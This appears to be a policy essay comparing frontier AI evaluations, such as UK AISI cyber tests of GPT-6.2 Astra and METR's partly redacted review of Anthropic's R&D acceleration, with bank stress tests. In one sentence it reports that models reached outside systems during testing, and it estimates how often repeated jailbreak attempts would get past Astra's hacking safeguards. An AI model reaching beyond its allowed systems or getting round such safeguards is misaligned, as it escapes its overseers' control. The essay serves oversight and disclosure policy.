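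Testers also need harder tasks ready before models solve the current ones. Zero Energy took five months to build and the American reviews last at most a month, so a government that starts building a test when a new model arrives will finish too late.

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the tests in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), so the results don't describe the versions the public can use. The simulated network also had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start. The results therefore don't show that GPT-6.2 Astra could break into a real company as easily.

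Testing a model under conditions that favour the attacker makes a failure more convincing but a success less so. A model that can't break into an undefended network with its safeguards off is unlikely to do better against a real company. If it does break in, its safeguards or a company's defenders might still stop it in a real attack. The Federal Reserve faced a similar problem in 2009 and published each bank's shortfall before and after counting recent deals and earnings. AI testers could similarly publish results with safeguards off and on, provided they test the safeguards as hard as they test the model.

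### METR's redacted assessment

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, is not part of any government, but its recent work at Anthropic resembles what the accord expects of outside auditors. Its staff spent more than 11 weeks there, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but did not pay it.

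METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as three times.

METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other AI developers move faster.

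Outsiders can therefore read the verdict but can't fully check it. One published measure, based on benchmark scores, gives a speed-up of 1.9 times, but other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gives 1.4. If the best reasons for preferring a figure near two are in the redacted evidence, readers have to trust METR's judgement.

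An invented example shows what that costs. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that research has or has not doubled in speed. A careful evaluator would get the answer right 90% of the time and a careless one 50% of the time. The reader is 75% sure that the evaluator is careful. After a report that research has doubled in speed, the reader's confidence should be

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 80%.

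If the reader could inspect the evidence and see that the evaluator had been careful, it would be 90%.

Redaction can also create suspicion, because the company decides what to remove after seeing the findings. Bouvard and colleagues' model of selective silence suggests that readers should then assume the missing parts are unwelcome. METR's terms guard against the worst of this suspicion by letting it disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether its conclusions depended on the redacted material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing.

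Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 shows how much information is lost when a result is reported only as below a threshold. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), it put its central estimate just below two and called a higher true figure plausible, though it thought the estimate more likely too high than too low. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. Readers of the public version could not tell whether the figure was 1.97 or 1.2, just as a pass doesn't show whether a bank was barely or far above the hurdle.

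METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed little risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the assessment, even with its redactions, led many readers to expect faster progress. One reason may be that METR (2026) had publicly judged in May that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion. An evaluator that never criticises a company can't show that it would, just as a regulator that never fails a weak bank can't show that it is strict. Limited disclosure can be credible if the evaluator has a record of such criticism and controls its own conclusions, but a newly hired auditor will not have that record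 yet.

Even if people trust METR, the arrangement may not give outsiders enough control. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach to independent evaluation will create meaningful oversight. A company's right to redact is also hard to reconcile with the full editorial control that the AI Evaluator Forum asks for.

### A remedy before the result

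The theoretical case for hiding weak banks among strong ones is that revealing a bank's weakness can start a run. This mostly doesn't apply to dangerous models, because revealing that a model is good at hacking doesn't make it better at hacking.

An agency may still keep a bad result quiet if it can't act on it. Publishing it would alarm people, anger the developer and tell attackers which model to use, without making anyone safer. If the developer has already agreed to delay the release or restrict access, the same finding would trigger that precaution. This part of Judge's argument carries over best.

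When a test comes with a remedy, outsiders also have a stronger claim to see the evidence. In a 2025 speech, the Federal Reserve's Michael Barr said rigour and transparency were "doubly important" in the 2009 test because public money might be used. Similarly, a government that can hold back a company's AI product should have to justify doing so.

OpenAI prepared safeguards before releasing Astra. It reports that Astra refused 91.5% of test requests designed to get around the model's limits on hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But if each request had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, someone who tried 20 would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI also applies stricter limits to accounts it considers higher risk, which should make repeated attempts harder.

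Each remedy works only under certain conditions. Delaying a release works only if the test finishes before the release and the developer is willing to wait or the government can force it to. A developer can restrict access only while it controls the model. It loses that control once it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make the model work), because it can't take them back.

Mehta would have faster growth in a model's capabilities automatically trigger stronger safeguards, much as riskier assets require a bank to hold more capital. Nobody would have to argue for a precaution in the week of a product launch. But an automatic rule needs a reliable measure to trigger it, and AI testers don't have one as good as bank capital.

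### Where the comparison breaks down

A bank supervisor can add up losses on mortgages, credit cards and bonds because they all reduce the same capital. Nobody can add a model's skill at hacking to its knowledge of chemistry this way. Mehta proposes three separate measures, based on computing power, hours of adversarial testing, and how robust a model's alignment is. The hours of testing measure how hard people looked for problems, which is useful but doesn't show how safe the model is.

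A common scale is difficult to build even for hacking alone. AISI estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete by itself with 80% reliability, measured by the time human experts need. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 that it was doubling every 4.7 months. The later estimate also assumed a cap on how much text a model could process, so the measure depends partly on how much text testers allow.

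Grading tasks by difficulty has problems too. Irregular, a security testing firm, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model solved 63% of easy challenges and 30% of medium ones, but 39% of hard ones. Either the sample was small or the grades don't match what models find difficult. Neither Astra nor Sol solved any challenge in the top grade, so those results don't show which model is more capable. Without a common unit, a government can still compare models on the same tasks, but it should be wary of combining different dangers into one score.

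Supervisors can also check their loss estimates against past recessions and banks' later losses. AI has no comparable history of disasters, only a short list of incidents. These include cases that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI disclosed in 2026, in which models reached outside systems during testing. Mehta wants companies to report dangerous capabilities and security breaches to a government clearinghouse, which would slowly build a better record. Until then, a test result is a reasonable basis for taking precautions, but a poor one for estimating how likely a catastrophe is.

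Publishing more detail about AI tests is also riskier than publishing a bank's loan losses, because a full account of how a model broke into a network might help someone repeat the attack. Publishing the tasks would let developers prepare for them, much as banks can game a known test. Testers can usually publish success rates, costs and test conditions while withholding the method of attack. For outsiders to trust the published results, someone independent of both the developer and the tester should see what the tester withheld.

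Banks usually change more slowly between tests than AI models do. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview solved The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three for the earlier version. Two equally capable versions would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time, so this alone is weak evidence of improvement. But the newer version also solved an industrial control range that no earlier model had solved. A safety finding therefore covers only the version that testers examined, and it stays useful only if developers report significant changes and allow new tests. Krywko warns in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are already changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

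The audience is also less clear. Investors and depositors can act on a bank's results the same day by buying shares or withdrawing money. Someone who reads that a model is dangerous often has no such decision to make. Network defenders are an exception. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that after the Zero Energy results the National Cyber Security Centre said organisations must reassess their resilience now. Defenders need to know what attackers can do and how cheaply, not whether a particular company deserves trust.

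Discovery therefore matters more than reassurance in AI tests, though bank tests aim for both. But American AI reviews are voluntary, unlike bank stress tests, and the White House has not committed to publishing even the framework for them. If officials can't require a developer to act or tell the public what they found, discovering a danger may change very little.
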